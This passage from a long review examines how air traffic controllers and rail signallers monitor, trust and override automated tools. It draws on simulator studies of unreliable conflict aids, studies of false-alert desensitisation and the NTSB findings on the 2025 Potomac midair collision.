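Rail signallers do a job much like a controller's. They keep trains safely apart and decide which should go first. In parts of Britain, they have worked for decades alongside software that sets the routes. The software follows the timetable and applies priority rules when trains run late. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to use their experience to judge when to step in.

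Observers sat beside 21 signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes at a time and recorded what each was doing every five seconds. All the signallers had at least five years' experience with the software. On average, they spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening, but the monitoring share ranged from 16% to 73%. Even signallers working at the same desk at the same time of day, with almost the same trains, differed widely.

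Their opinions of the software were mixed, despite their long experience. All agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, but most said it did not during disruption. Like controllers, they had learned when they could rely on it. The group was neutral on whether they trusted it overall.

Signallers who intervened more than others at the same desk trusted the software less and were less likely to say they understood how it worked or why it made its decisions. But those who monitored most did not report less trust than those who monitored least. Distrust seems to have led signallers to take over from the software more often, but not to watch it more closely.

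This comparison involved only eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers compared answers to 19 statements for three kinds of activity, so about three of the 57 comparisons would be significant by chance. Nine were, which suggests that at least some of the differences are real. Understanding and trust may also influence each other. A signaller who can predict the software has less need to step in, and one who constantly overrides it has fewer chances to learn what it would have done.

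Operators can also intervene without checking the software. A signaller may set a route before the software does because she prefers her own plan, without finding out what the software would have chosen.

### Four differences that are easy to confuse

Controllers differ from other operators in several ways at once, and any of these could affect how closely they check a tool.

#### Familiarity with automation

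Experience probably teaches people how good a particular system is, which could raise or lower their trust in it. Zou and Borst suggest that familiarity makes people more accepting, but many of the pilots and signallers were wary of automation despite years of experience with it. Bekier and Molesworth's participants became less willing to accept high levels of automation after working with it. People who are familiar with drones may also never have seen a route-planning algorithm make a mistake.

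#### Professional role

Zou and Borst asked participants how they would like to intervene in the complex scenario. Controllers tended to prefer blocking off airspace to protect crewed aircraft, while drone experts preferred to steer the drones. The two groups seem to have understood their role differently. A controller who feels responsible for the landing aircraft has a reason to look closely at a drone's route even if she trusts the software as much as a drone engineer does.

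#### Manual skill

People are better placed to notice software's mistakes if they can do the same task unaided. Flying's *Keeping Cognitive Skills Sharp* reports on a study in which airline pilots' manual flying skills had stayed reasonably intact, but they struggled to keep track of their position and solve problems without automated aids. Pilots who fly by hand as often as they can may therefore not be practising the skills they need to check a navigation computer. Throughout a shift, controllers work out where aircraft are going, which is the skill they need to check a conflict-detection tool, though it would help them much less to check a drone's battery range.

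#### The quality of the tool

People in any profession might become suspicious of a tool that gives as many unneeded alerts as short-term conflict alert does. Pilots have much less reason to check an autopilot that holds its altitude on nearly every flight. Controllers' reputation for suspicion and pilots' reputation for trust might therefore come from their equipment.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

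A fair test would give both groups the same tool, with the same error rate and the same information on the screen. Checking the tool's output would take both groups the same time, the rest of their workload would be equal, and their mistakes would have similar consequences. The groups would also match in age and years of experience.

Skill is harder to equalise, because controllers will be better at any task that involves air traffic. One solution is to have both groups do two tasks, one with air traffic that suits controllers and one with drones that suits drone operators. The table gives invented results for three cases, as the percentage of the tool's outputs that each group checks.

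| What drives checking | Controllers, traffic task | Controllers, drone task | Drone operators, traffic task | Drone operators, drone task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of the profession | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Skill at the task | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| The tool or the task itself | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Controllers check 60% of the outputs on the traffic task in all three cases, so testing only controllers on that task would not show which case is true. Adding drone operators on the traffic task would rule out the tool as the explanation, but separating habit from skill requires the drone task. To isolate the effect of familiarity with automation, the researchers would also need to test people with and without that experience in each profession.

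Experiments that compare controllers with other groups should use a tool that is sometimes wrong, and record what participants look at before they accept or reject its output. Suppose controllers reject 30% of safe routes and 30% of unsafe ones, while drone operators reject 5% of safe routes and 60% of unsafe ones. If every route in the experiment were safe, controllers would appear six times as critical, even though the drone operators are better at checking the tool's output because they can distinguish safe routes from unsafe ones, which the controllers cannot do.

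The experiment would also need to be much larger than existing comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference between two professions, it would need about 64 people from each, more than five times as many as Zou and Borst had. Recruiting that many controllers is hard, which may be why most experiments test how controllers respond to a tool's errors without including another profession.

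## Experiments in which controllers worked with unreliable aids

If a critical attitude protects controllers, they should notice when an aid fails. Researchers have tested this in simulators, sometimes with working or retired controllers but more often with students. These experiments can show whether controllers check the aids enough, but they don't compare controllers with another profession.

### Experienced controllers with a faulty aid

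Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid that detected conflicts in simulated traffic. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. They evidently had the skill to find the conflict, so the most likely explanation is that they over-relied on the aid and searched less carefully.

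The traffic followed Free Flight, a concept in which pilots choose their own headings, levels and speeds and are mainly responsible for avoiding each other. Controllers manage the flow and step in only if two aircraft get too close. A controller in this role has not decided, for example, that IVB995 should stop at FL 340 to stay below DJK0905, so she has no plan of her own to compare with the aid's output. Controllers who plan the traffic themselves might have done better. Still, the result shows that a controller's training and experience are not enough to make her catch an aid's errors.

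Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested controllers in mixed traffic, where some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance on this main task fell significantly when the aid was imperfect.

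The imperfect aid also made controllers more confident that they could manage without it, even though their performance fell. In Lee's experiments with the pasteurisation plant, people who trusted themselves more than the automation tended to take over from it. The aid's errors did not change how much controllers trusted the freely manoeuvring aircraft or how they looked at them.

### Why misses and false alerts do different damage

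When the aid gives a false alert, the controller can check the two aircraft and dismiss it. This takes time, and if it happens often she may become slower to respond to alerts. When the aid misses a conflict, she will find it only if she is already watching those aircraft or happens to scan past them. Once she knows that the aid misses conflicts, she has to keep searching all the traffic, which uses up much of the time the aid was supposed to save.

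In simulated drone missions, operators whose aid tended to miss faults looked away from their surveillance task to watch the instruments, while those whose aid tended to give false alerts were slower to turn to the instruments when an alert came. False alerts can also make people doubt the aid when it is silent, and in some experiments they did more damage overall than misses.

Rovira and Parasuraman found a marginal trend in the other direction, with controllers doing worse when the aid was prone to misses. The two findings may be compatible, because an overall score includes time lost on other tasks, while a detection score counts only the conflicts people find. The detection score probably matters more for controllers, since an undetected conflict can end in a collision.

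Experimenters can also make misses and false alerts equally common, which they are not in real traffic. The hypothetical tool that examined 1,000 pairs of aircraft missed 0.5 conflicts on average and gave 19.8 false alerts, so a miss would have to do about 40 times as much damage as a false alert for the two kinds of error to do equal damage overall. An experiment with equal numbers of each can't show which kind a designer should worry about more.

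### The first failure

Before an aid first fails, a controller has seen only its successes, and these can't teach her where it is weak. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, indicates how much the first failure should change her opinion. If an aid has made f errors in n outputs, the rule puts the chance that the next output is wrong at

(f + 1)/(n + 2)

After 98 correct outputs, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is 1 in 100. If it is wrong, the estimate roughly doubles, to 2 in 101. A second error in a row would raise it by about half, and one more by about a third. The first error also gives the controller her first example of the kind of traffic the aid gets wrong.

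A tool that is wrong only once in 1,000 cases usually fails after a long run of successes. To imitate this, researchers can let the aid fail only once for each participant, but then each person supplies a single observation. This requires far more participants than researchers could recruit from the small population of controllers, which is one reason so many of these experiments use students or other members of the public.

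Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested 192 participants this way at the University of Western Australia. Some had software that only highlighted conflicts and near misses, some had software that solved conflicts for them, and some had both. The table shows how many people in each group missed the single failure.

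| Software provided | What failed | People who missed the failure, compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Solving only | Solving | – |
| Highlighting and solving | Solving only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and solving | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

If the groups were equal, each had 48 people, so a difference of 8 points is about four people, which could be chance, but 42 points is about 20. When the highlighting worked, participants who had both kinds of software noticed the solving software's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had no highlighting. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants over-relied on the highlighting to know where to look.

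Highlighting is much closer than the other kind of software to the conflict-detection tools that controllers already have. The result does not fit well with the usual view that the more automation does for people, the worse they cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) describe a meta-analysis that supports the effect. Their own experiment, at the same university, partly supports it.

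Griffiths and colleagues had 204 students manage simulated sectors with a median of eight aircraft at a time. Half used software that highlighted conflicts, and half used software that solved them. Over three half-hour sessions, the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six. Students with highlighting resolved the missed conflicts 12.1 seconds faster than the other students, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of them they caught.

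People with highlighting did relatively well when it failed six times and badly when it failed once. Perhaps the early failures in the longer experiment taught them to search beyond the highlighted aircraft. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Griffiths and colleagues' students had first spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft without help, which may have made them better at detecting conflicts themselves. But if repeated failures do teach people to search, experiments with many failures will make an aid look safer than it would be in service, where failures are rare.

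### How people combine advice with their own judgement

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues investigated what happens within a single decision. Their 24 participants, whose average age was 22, were psychology students and other members of a research pool. Each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft over two sessions. For half the pairs, an aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside the aircraft. The aid was right 90% of the time, and its errors were equally common for conflicts and non-conflicts.

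With correct advice, participants were right 94% of the time, compared with 89% for matching pairs without advice. With wrong advice, their accuracy fell to 73%. If they had always followed the aid, their accuracy would have fallen to zero, so they were still using their own judgement. Correct advice did not speed them up, but wrong advice slowed their correct answers from 2.02 seconds to 2.48.

The researchers explained these results with a model in which each decision is a race between two counters. One accumulates evidence that the aircraft are in conflict, and the other evidence that they are not. The participant gives the answer whose counter reaches its threshold first. Advice can speed up the counter that agrees with it (excitation) or slow down the other one (inhibition).

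In an invented example, two aircraft are in conflict. The counter of evidence for a conflict rises by 1 unit per second, and the counter of evidence against rises by 0.5. The participant gives the answer whose counter first reaches the threshold of 2 units, which here is the correct answer, "conflict", after two seconds. If the aid wrongly displays "non-conflict" and this slows the conflict counter to 0.8 units per second, the participant still answers correctly, but after 2.5 seconds. If the wrong advice instead speeds up the opposing counter to 1.2 units per second, the participant gives the wrong answer after about 1.7 seconds. In the full model, the speeds also vary randomly from one decision to the next, so slowing the correct counter sometimes lets the wrong one reach its threshold first.

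Strickland and colleagues fitted the model to the data and found that inhibition was much stronger than excitation. Inhibition cannot produce an answer without evidence from the aircraft themselves. In that sense the participants applied some scrutiny in each decision, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points.

The instructions encouraged participants to be careful. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that accepting wrong advice would have much worse consequences than rejecting correct advice. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people might respond to the advice alone if they knew that the aid was more accurate than they were. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, later used aids of varying reliability to examine when people use an aid as an adviser and when it triggers their response.

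Overall, the aid raised accuracy from 89% to about 92%, but whether participants benefited depends on how heavily each error is penalized. With the aid, they gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting correct advice and lost nine for accepting wrong advice. They did not know the exact penalties. Based on the rounded averages, they scored about 0.62 points per pair, less than the 0.69 or so they would have scored if they had ignored the advice and stayed at 89%.

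The participants were students, not controllers, and the task left out much of what controllers do. Participants saw two aircraft at a time, always at the same level, and did not have to resolve conflicts. There were no borderline cases, since conflicting pairs would pass within 1.5 NM of each other and the others would stay at least 8.5 NM apart. The software also told participants immediately when they were wrong, whereas a controller may never find out about a conflict that both she and the tool missed. Researchers had previously tested expert controllers on the same kind of task, so the experiment could be repeated with controllers, but the result might differ in a full sector.

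### How reliable an aid has to be

Strickland and colleagues' results can also show how an aid becomes too unreliable to be useful. Correct advice added 5 percentage points to accuracy, and wrong advice took away 16. If those effects stayed the same whatever the aid's reliability, r, the aid would improve accuracy overall only when

5r > 16(1 − r)

This requires r to be above 16/21, or about 76%. Participants would presumably pay less attention to a worse aid, but if the benefit and the harm shrank by the same proportion, the break-even point would stay the same.

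The result is close to an earlier estimate by Wickens and Dixon. As Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid less than 70 to 75% reliable may leave people worse off than having none. People could avoid the harm by ignoring a bad aid, but often they don't. When Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes, the students were significantly slower with an aid that was right only half the time than with no aid.

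Zhang and colleagues also tested an aid that was 82% reliable. They excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when this aid was wrong, reasoning that these students were not engaging with the task. But people who over-rely on an aid would produce the same results, so the exclusions may have removed the participants for whom a reliable aid was most dangerous.

A provider would struggle to apply any such threshold, because reliability has several meanings. Strickland and colleagues' figure of 90% was the share of all pairs that the aid classified correctly, while Griffiths and colleagues' figure of 80% was the share of conflicts that the software dealt with. The invented tool that examined 1,000 pairs is far above the threshold on both measures, but far below it if reliability means the share of alerts that are real.

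In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) had 24 participants handle medium or heavy simulated traffic, by hand and with an aid that detected conflicts and proposed solutions. The aid was unreliable in some runs, where the researchers also varied how much time participants had before a secondary conflict. Even when unreliable, the aid improved performance and reduced workload at both traffic levels. It did not reduce participants' awareness of the situation. They trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much.

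Trapsilawati and colleagues measured performance over whole runs, where help with many conflicts can outweigh harm in a few, while Metzger and Parasuraman's result concerned one conflict. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. The type of failure may also matter. A bad advisory still directs participants to the aircraft involved, so they may notice the problem, but an aid that misses a conflict gives them no reason to look.

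The benefits are also consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that complacency affects experts as well as novices, because an expert can become complacent with an aid that improves her average performance. Average performance is a poor measure of safety for a tool meant to prevent rare collisions.

### Controllers who no longer look for conflicts

Even if automation detects every conflict, controllers might be less prepared to resolve one because they would know less about the surrounding traffic. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, describe a 2015 NASA simulation that tested this with eight retired American controllers, who averaged about 25 years' experience. In some runs, the display hid all the traffic until the software detected a conflict. It then showed every aircraft, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and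 the controller had to resolve the conflict. In other runs, the same controllers watched the traffic throughout and pressed a key when they found a conflict themselves.

Controllers issued a solution within 30 seconds for 59% of the conflicts they had found themselves and 49% of those the software had found. The gap appeared in both normal and heavier traffic. It suggests that searching for conflicts gives controllers a head start on solving them.

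In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues then analysed only the hour-long runs, and the gap almost disappeared (53% and 51%). Controllers took an average of 68 seconds to solve conflicts they had found themselves and 45 seconds to solve those the software had found, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average times had also been somewhat shorter for conflicts found by the software when the 20-minute runs were included.

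Screen recordings showed that controllers sometimes waited so that they could fit a solution into a larger plan, so a slow solution was not necessarily worse. When the software found the conflict, they tended to "see and fix" it immediately. In the runs where it did so, they also had a lower workload and answered questions about the traffic with similar accuracy, though they took a second longer. Mercer and colleagues concede that such a small delay may mean little. The simulation is better evidence that automation changes how controllers work than that it makes them less capable. Controllers in the simulation also had little opportunity to catch a conflict the software had missed, because they normally could not see the aircraft.

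In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 professional controllers in Toulouse for a simulation in which the automation malfunctioned, and analysed data from 17. The traffic was dense, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. Controllers worked for eight minutes with advanced tools, then eight with tools like those in current use. For the last eight minutes they used the advanced tools again, this time with faults. One tool marked conflicts as being dealt with but did nothing about them, and the medium-term conflict detection displayed conflicts that made no sense.

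Performance did not differ significantly between the three phases, and only 16% of the controllers' worst moments came during the malfunctions, compared with 42% in each of the other two phases. These results are weaker evidence that controllers can cope with faulty automation than they seem, because the measure of performance was strange. Every minute, the controller received a message and rated her satisfaction with her handling of the traffic from 1 to 5. The researchers divided an expert observer's rating of her performance by her own rating, then divided the result by the time she took to respond to the message.

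Suppose two controllers respond equally fast. The expert rates the first controller 4 and she rates herself 5, so her ratio is 0.8. The expert rates the second controller 2 and she also rates herself 2, so her ratio is 1. The second controller gets the better score although the expert thought she had done much worse. The index also does not count the faults controllers noticed. The expert's ratings are more informative. They did not differ significantly between phases either, but with 17 controllers the test could have missed a moderate effect. Every controller also encountered the malfunctions last, after 16 minutes of practice with the traffic.

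### Does distrust help people catch failures?

Griffiths and colleagues asked their students every three minutes how much they trusted the automation, on a scale from 1 to 10. Students who trusted it less than others were not significantly better at catching the conflicts it missed. When a student's trust rose one point above her own average, her odds of catching the next conflict it missed were 1.36 times as high. The researchers suggest that her trust may have risen because she had become better at predicting what the automation would do.

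Workload had a larger effect. When a student's workload rose a point above her own average, her odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally caught 80% of them would catch about 70%. Fatigue also reduced the odds by a factor of 1.4. These relationships may not be stable, since an earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust made people slower to respond and that workload had no effect. But neither experiment gives much reason to think that distrustful people are generally safer.

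Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, used a NASA simulation in which controllers had to deliver aircraft on schedule with the help of software that advised speeds. The experimenters varied the errors in the wind forecast and in the assumed performance of the aircraft, so the advice was usually more or less accurate rather than completely right or wrong. Hunt compared the speeds controllers issued with the speeds the software advised, and measured trust with a questionnaire. She concluded that the controllers' attitude of trust was distinct from their strategies for relying on the tool.

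Knowing when to distrust an aid seems to help people catch its failures. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) told participants in a simulation how reliable to expect their conflict detection software to be, and for some participants the expected reliability changed during the task. The software missed one conflict, and participants were better at detecting the miss if they expected low reliability at the time, even though they had not yet seen the software fail. This supports Procter and Rouncefield's idea of trust contours, since controllers who know that a tool is weak on climbing aircraft have a similar warning. But the warning has to be correct, because participants who expected high reliability when the failure came were worse at detecting it. Trust had also been rising before the failure as the software kept working.

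## Alerts that controllers disregard in operation

Controllers get the same kinds of alert for years, and most need no action. They have to dismiss those quickly, because investigating each one at length would take time away from other traffic. But a controller may gradually stop making the brief check that makes it safe to dismiss an alert.

Suppose flights like IVB995 regularly stop their climb at FL 340, safely below crossing traffic, and the software raises an alert each time because it has no record of the stop. At first, the controller checks the altitude, sees the aircraft levelling off and moves on. After dozens of these alerts, she recognises the pattern and stops checking. If 99 in 100 are false, she is right to ignore those 99. In the remaining case, the pilot has climbed through FL 340 by mistake, but the alert looks the same. Ignoring that alert is under-reliance, even though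 she responded to it exactly as she did to the false ones.

FAA rules, as Allendoerfer and colleagues quote them, require a controller to evaluate the reason for a conflict alert without delay and then take appropriate action. After evaluating it, the controller may decide that no action is appropriate.

### Four reasons for no response

A log of alerts and the instructions that followed them might contain an alert about IVB995 with no instruction after it. At least four different sequences of events could explain this.

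| What happened | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller had already acted | She had told the pilot to stop at FL 340 | Earlier radio recordings |
| She judged the alert unneeded | She saw that the aircraft was levelling off | A record of where she looked, or her own account |
| She did not notice it | She was on the telephone to the next sector | A record of where she looked, or her own account |
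| She noticed it and wrongly dismissed it | She assumed that the aircraft was levelling off, but it was still climbing | Her own account, compared with the radar tracks |

Working controllers do not normally wear eye-tracking equipment, so investigators usually depend on what the controller remembers. A controller who dismissed an alert in half a second may not remember it.

According to UXPA Magazine's *Safer Skies*, the FAA asked for research in 2006 because of accidents and incidents in which controllers seemed not to have seen or heard an alert. The resulting study, by Allendoerfer and colleagues, found no such incidents in its sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, but they could still be common enough to matter. If one alert in 1,000 led to an incident because nobody acted, a sample of that size would contain no such cases about a fifth of the time. At that rate, a centre with ten alerts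 a day would have three or four such incidents a year.

### The search for a cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to respond late, or not at all, to a real alarm after many false ones. If it affects controllers, those at centres with a larger share of false alerts should respond to true alerts less often or more slowly.

Wickens and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 497 alerts from five American en-route centres. They classed each alert as true or false and recorded whether an aircraft's path changed in response, how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost separation. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to leave true alerts without a response and no slower to respond, and losses of separation were no more common.

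The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent. They found that controllers often responded to conflicts before the alert, and considered this desirable. If a controller has already turned one of the aircraft, we cannot tell from her lack of response to the alert whether she trusts it. Anticipating conflicts also partly protects her from the cry-wolf effect, because she does not depend on the alert to find them.

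The result is reassuring, but comparing five centres can reveal only a very strong correlation. If each centre counts as one observation, the correlation between false alerts and poor responses would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The sample also averaged only about 53 true alerts per centre. If controllers wrongly dismissed 2% of true alerts at one centre and 6% at another, the counts would be about one and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

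False alerts could also have slowed controllers at all five centres by about the same amount. Comparing the centres would not reveal this. The researchers would have needed a centre with very few false alerts, or records from before and after a change in the software.

Radar tracks also do not record what the controller was thinking, and an aircraft may turn after an alert only because its route bends there. The results may not apply to control towers either. American en-route centres now show conflict alerts without sound, while towers use both a visual alert and a sound, which is harder to ignore and more irritating when the alert is wrong.

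### What controllers report afterwards

Controllers' own reports can supply some of what the recordings lack. In *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) analysed 370 reports that controllers filed with NASA's voluntary safety reporting scheme between 2015 and 2020.

One of these reports describes a wrongly dismissed alert. An aircraft was flying along an airway at 6,000 feet when a low-altitude warning began to flash. The controller was used to seeing this warning for aircraft at safe altitudes and remembered the airway's minimum as 6,000 feet, so the controller took the warning for "yet another erroneous alert". The minimum was actually 6,400 feet. The controller had a specific reason for dismissing the warning, much as Procter and Rouncefield's controllers do when they use their knowledge of a tool's weak spots, but the reason depended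 on a remembered number that the controller did not look up.

The same controller wrote that erroneous altitude warnings "desensitize us to those alerts", and another blamed them for some complacency. Both controllers directly describe a cry-wolf effect, but with altitude warnings rather than conflict alerts. They were also explaining their own mistakes, and may have found it easier to blame the equipment.

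The reports about conflict alerts suggest that controllers pay attention to alerts about problems they had not noticed. Ruskin and colleagues classed 88 of 194 conflict-alert cases as misses by the controller. A miss meant that the controller recognised the problem only after the software had raised the alert, not that the controller ignored the alert. The safety net seems to have worked as intended in many of these cases. However, a controller who ignores an alert without consequences has little reason to file a report, and may not know that there is anything to report.

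Another report shows that a controller can break the rules by dismissing an alert even when she has read the traffic correctly. An airport alarm indicated that a landing aircraft should abandon its approach and go around. The controller let it land because the other aircraft had cleared the runway. A colleague later pointed out that controllers had to obey this alarm, and was shocked to find that others on the crew had thought it was optional. Such a rule prevents controllers from wrongly dismissing alarms, but it causes some unnecessary go-arounds. Applying it to conflict alerts would be much more disruptive because so many of them need no action.

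Ruskin and colleagues also interviewed three former controllers, one of whom recalled conflict and low-altitude alerts going off "100 times a day". The two alerts made the same sound, so a controller had to look at the display to tell which one had gone off. The former controllers also described people turning off or covering up various loud alarms. Muffling an alarm may be a sensible response to noise at first, but it makes the next alarm easier to miss.

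Alarms that sound alike may also contribute to a cry-wolf effect. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West Africa's upper airspace, warns that controllers might disregard a system's alerts if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as its other alarms. The system there produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day, but this count does not show whether controllers disregarded any of them.

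### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The conflict alert was active less than half a minute before the collision, but the official investigation did not find that the controller had ignored it.

The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River as the airliner approached from the south and circled to land on runway 33. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airport's other traffic. He was using visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, with no set minimum distance. The timings below come from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

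| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter about the airliner. Its instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight and requests visual separation, which the controller approves. |
| 26 | The conflict alert begins. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter whether it has the airliner in sight. |
| 17 | He tells it to pass behind the airliner, but one of the helicopter's pilots presses a transmit switch and blocks most of the instruction. |
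| 15 | The instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight and again requests visual separation, which the controller approves. |
| 7 | The alert stops. |
| 5 | Another airliner calls, and the controller is talking to it when the collision happens. |
| 0 | The alert starts again. |

The alert consisted of a sound, the letters "CA" flashing beside both aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list of conflicts. The controller spoke to the helicopter about six seconds after the alert began, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as the Board's chair, Homendy (2026) says he recalled noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic. It is therefore unclear how far the alert prompted him, but he did respond to the situation.

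His response, however, was too weak. The NTSB found that, with the aircraft so close, he should have issued a safety alert to both crews, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or climb. It concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision. About 20 seconds remained when he spoke, the least time that Allendoerfer and colleagues thought a controller, pilot and aircraft would need to respond to an alert.

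None of the four explanations for a missing response fits this case, and someone relying on response statistics could easily miss what went wrong. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted traffic advisories, visual separation clearances and questions about whether a pilot had the traffic in sight as responses, so the controller would count as having responded both before and after the alert. Radar tracks would be no clearer, because the airliner was turning to line up with the runway anyway.

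#### A check that was not independent

The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, so his check relied on the same people whose earlier report was the source of the mistake. The NTSB found that the instructor pilot had reported the traffic in sight without positively identifying it. Five airliners were approaching from the south in the dark, and poor radio reception had kept the crew from hearing that this one was circling to another runway. The controller's question did not say where the airliner was, so a pilot looking at the wrong aircraft could sincerely answer yes.

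The radar display and the alert were better evidence than the pilot's assurances, because neither depended on what he thought he could see. According to Homendy, the controller later said the helicopter was "way closer" to the airliner than it should have been, yet he accepted the pilot's second assurance. The Board thought the controller probably expected the helicopter to stay clear because visual separation had worked so often before. His reliance on the pilot resembles over-reliance on a tool.

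#### Workload and frequent alerts

The controller was also very busy. About 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, and he spent 60% of the last two minutes speaking or listening on the radio. Earlier that evening he had felt "a little overwhelmed" with about 10 aircraft. The NTSB concluded that combining the two control positions had increased his workload and harmed his performance. Enough staff were available to keep the positions separate. The NTSB also reasoned that asking a question took less mental effort than composing a safety alert.

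Conflict alerts were common at the tower. In the 30 minutes before the accident, investigators could hear an alert behind 18 of the controller's transmissions, though some transmissions captured the same alert. Radar data for the last 18 minutes contained five separate alerts. Controllers said they often received alerts for aircraft that were moving apart, and that alerts continued after they had dealt with the problem.

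NTSB investigators cited the earlier finding that frequent nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, Wilson (2026), the head of its human-performance group, called desensitisation "a concern". But the Board did not conclude that this controller distrusted the alert or had become desensitised to it, and its statement of probable cause mentions neither possibility.

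That statement first lists the helicopter route's closeness to the runway approach and the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings. It also cites "overreliance on visual separation" across the air traffic system and the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively. It lists the tower team's high workload and the missing safety alerts as additional causes.

The accounts of the other people in the tower show how hard it is to establish whether someone noticed an alert. Homendy says the assistant controller heard it while writing down what the helicopters were doing. The assistant controller also heard her colleague question the helicopter crew, so she may have thought he was dealing with it. The supervisor did not recall the alert. He may not have heard it, or he may have forgotten it. The Board described him as complacent after more than two hours in the supervisor's position,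 but it was referring to the operation as a whole.

#### Making urgent alerts look urgent

The tower's software uses three methods to detect conflicts, some based on where aircraft are going and others on how close they already are. Controllers see and hear the same alert whichever method triggers it, so they have to judge for themselves how serious the conflict is. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues, researchers at the FAA, had already recommended alerts with several levels of urgency in 2007.

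At Washington, a more urgent alert could have saved only part of the six seconds before the controller spoke. It might have helped more by making him doubt the pilot's assurance and give a firm instruction. Graded alerts would also let controllers filter out routine alerts without treating every alert as routine, provided few false alerts received the highest grade.

### When there is no alert

Over-reliance on a tool's silence is harder to find in operational records, because there is no alert to investigate.

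Ruskin and colleagues classed 11 of the conflict-alert cases in their reports as misses by the software and only 4 as false alarms. Misses outnumber false alarms because people are much more likely to report them, not because the software makes them more often. A miss also does not show that the controller was relying on the software. In one report about an altitude warning, a controller sent an aircraft over an obstacle at 3,000 feet where the minimum was 3,700, and realised the mistake only after the aircraft had passed. The warning had flashed, but nobody heard a sound. The controller may have been counting on the sound, or may have forgotten the obstacle.

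The Washington alert also stopped seven seconds before the collision, while the aircraft were still converging. Nothing in the NTSB's analysis of the controller's performance suggests that he took the silence to mean the helicopter had moved clear, although a controller could interpret it that way. He had already approved visual separation again before the alert stopped.

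## Which explanations help a controller judge a tool

The alert at Washington did not show how urgent the conflict was. A display could show a controller how close the aircraft will come, which turns are safe, or how the software arrived at its advice. But all of this takes time to read, and some of it would look just as convincing if the software were wrong.

### One conflict on six displays

Suppose IVB995 is flying north and DJK0905 is flying west, both at FL 360 and 480 knots. Each is 40 NM from the point where their paths cross, so both will reach it in five minutes. A third flight, ABC123, is to the west and blocks any useful left turn. The software proposes turning IVB995 15 degrees to the right so that it passes behind DJK0905.

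When two aircraft fly at the same speed on perpendicular tracks, each a distance d from the crossing point, turning one of them by an angle θ leaves a miss distance of

d × √2 × sin(θ/2)

With d at 40 NM, a 15-degree turn leaves 7.4 NM. A 10-degree turn leaves 4.9 NM, which is slightly too little.

The simplest display draws the proposed heading as a line from aircraft IVB995, perhaps with the predicted separation of 7.4 NM printed beside it. The controller can compare that number with the 5 NM minimum and with her own estimate from the radar.

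The Solution Space Diagram shows the range of safe headings and speeds. At IVB995's present speed, it would show that DJK0905 blocks every heading within about 10 degrees of the current one, and that ABC123 blocks more headings on the left. The controller can see that the proposed turn avoids conflict with both aircraft, and that a 20-degree turn would too.

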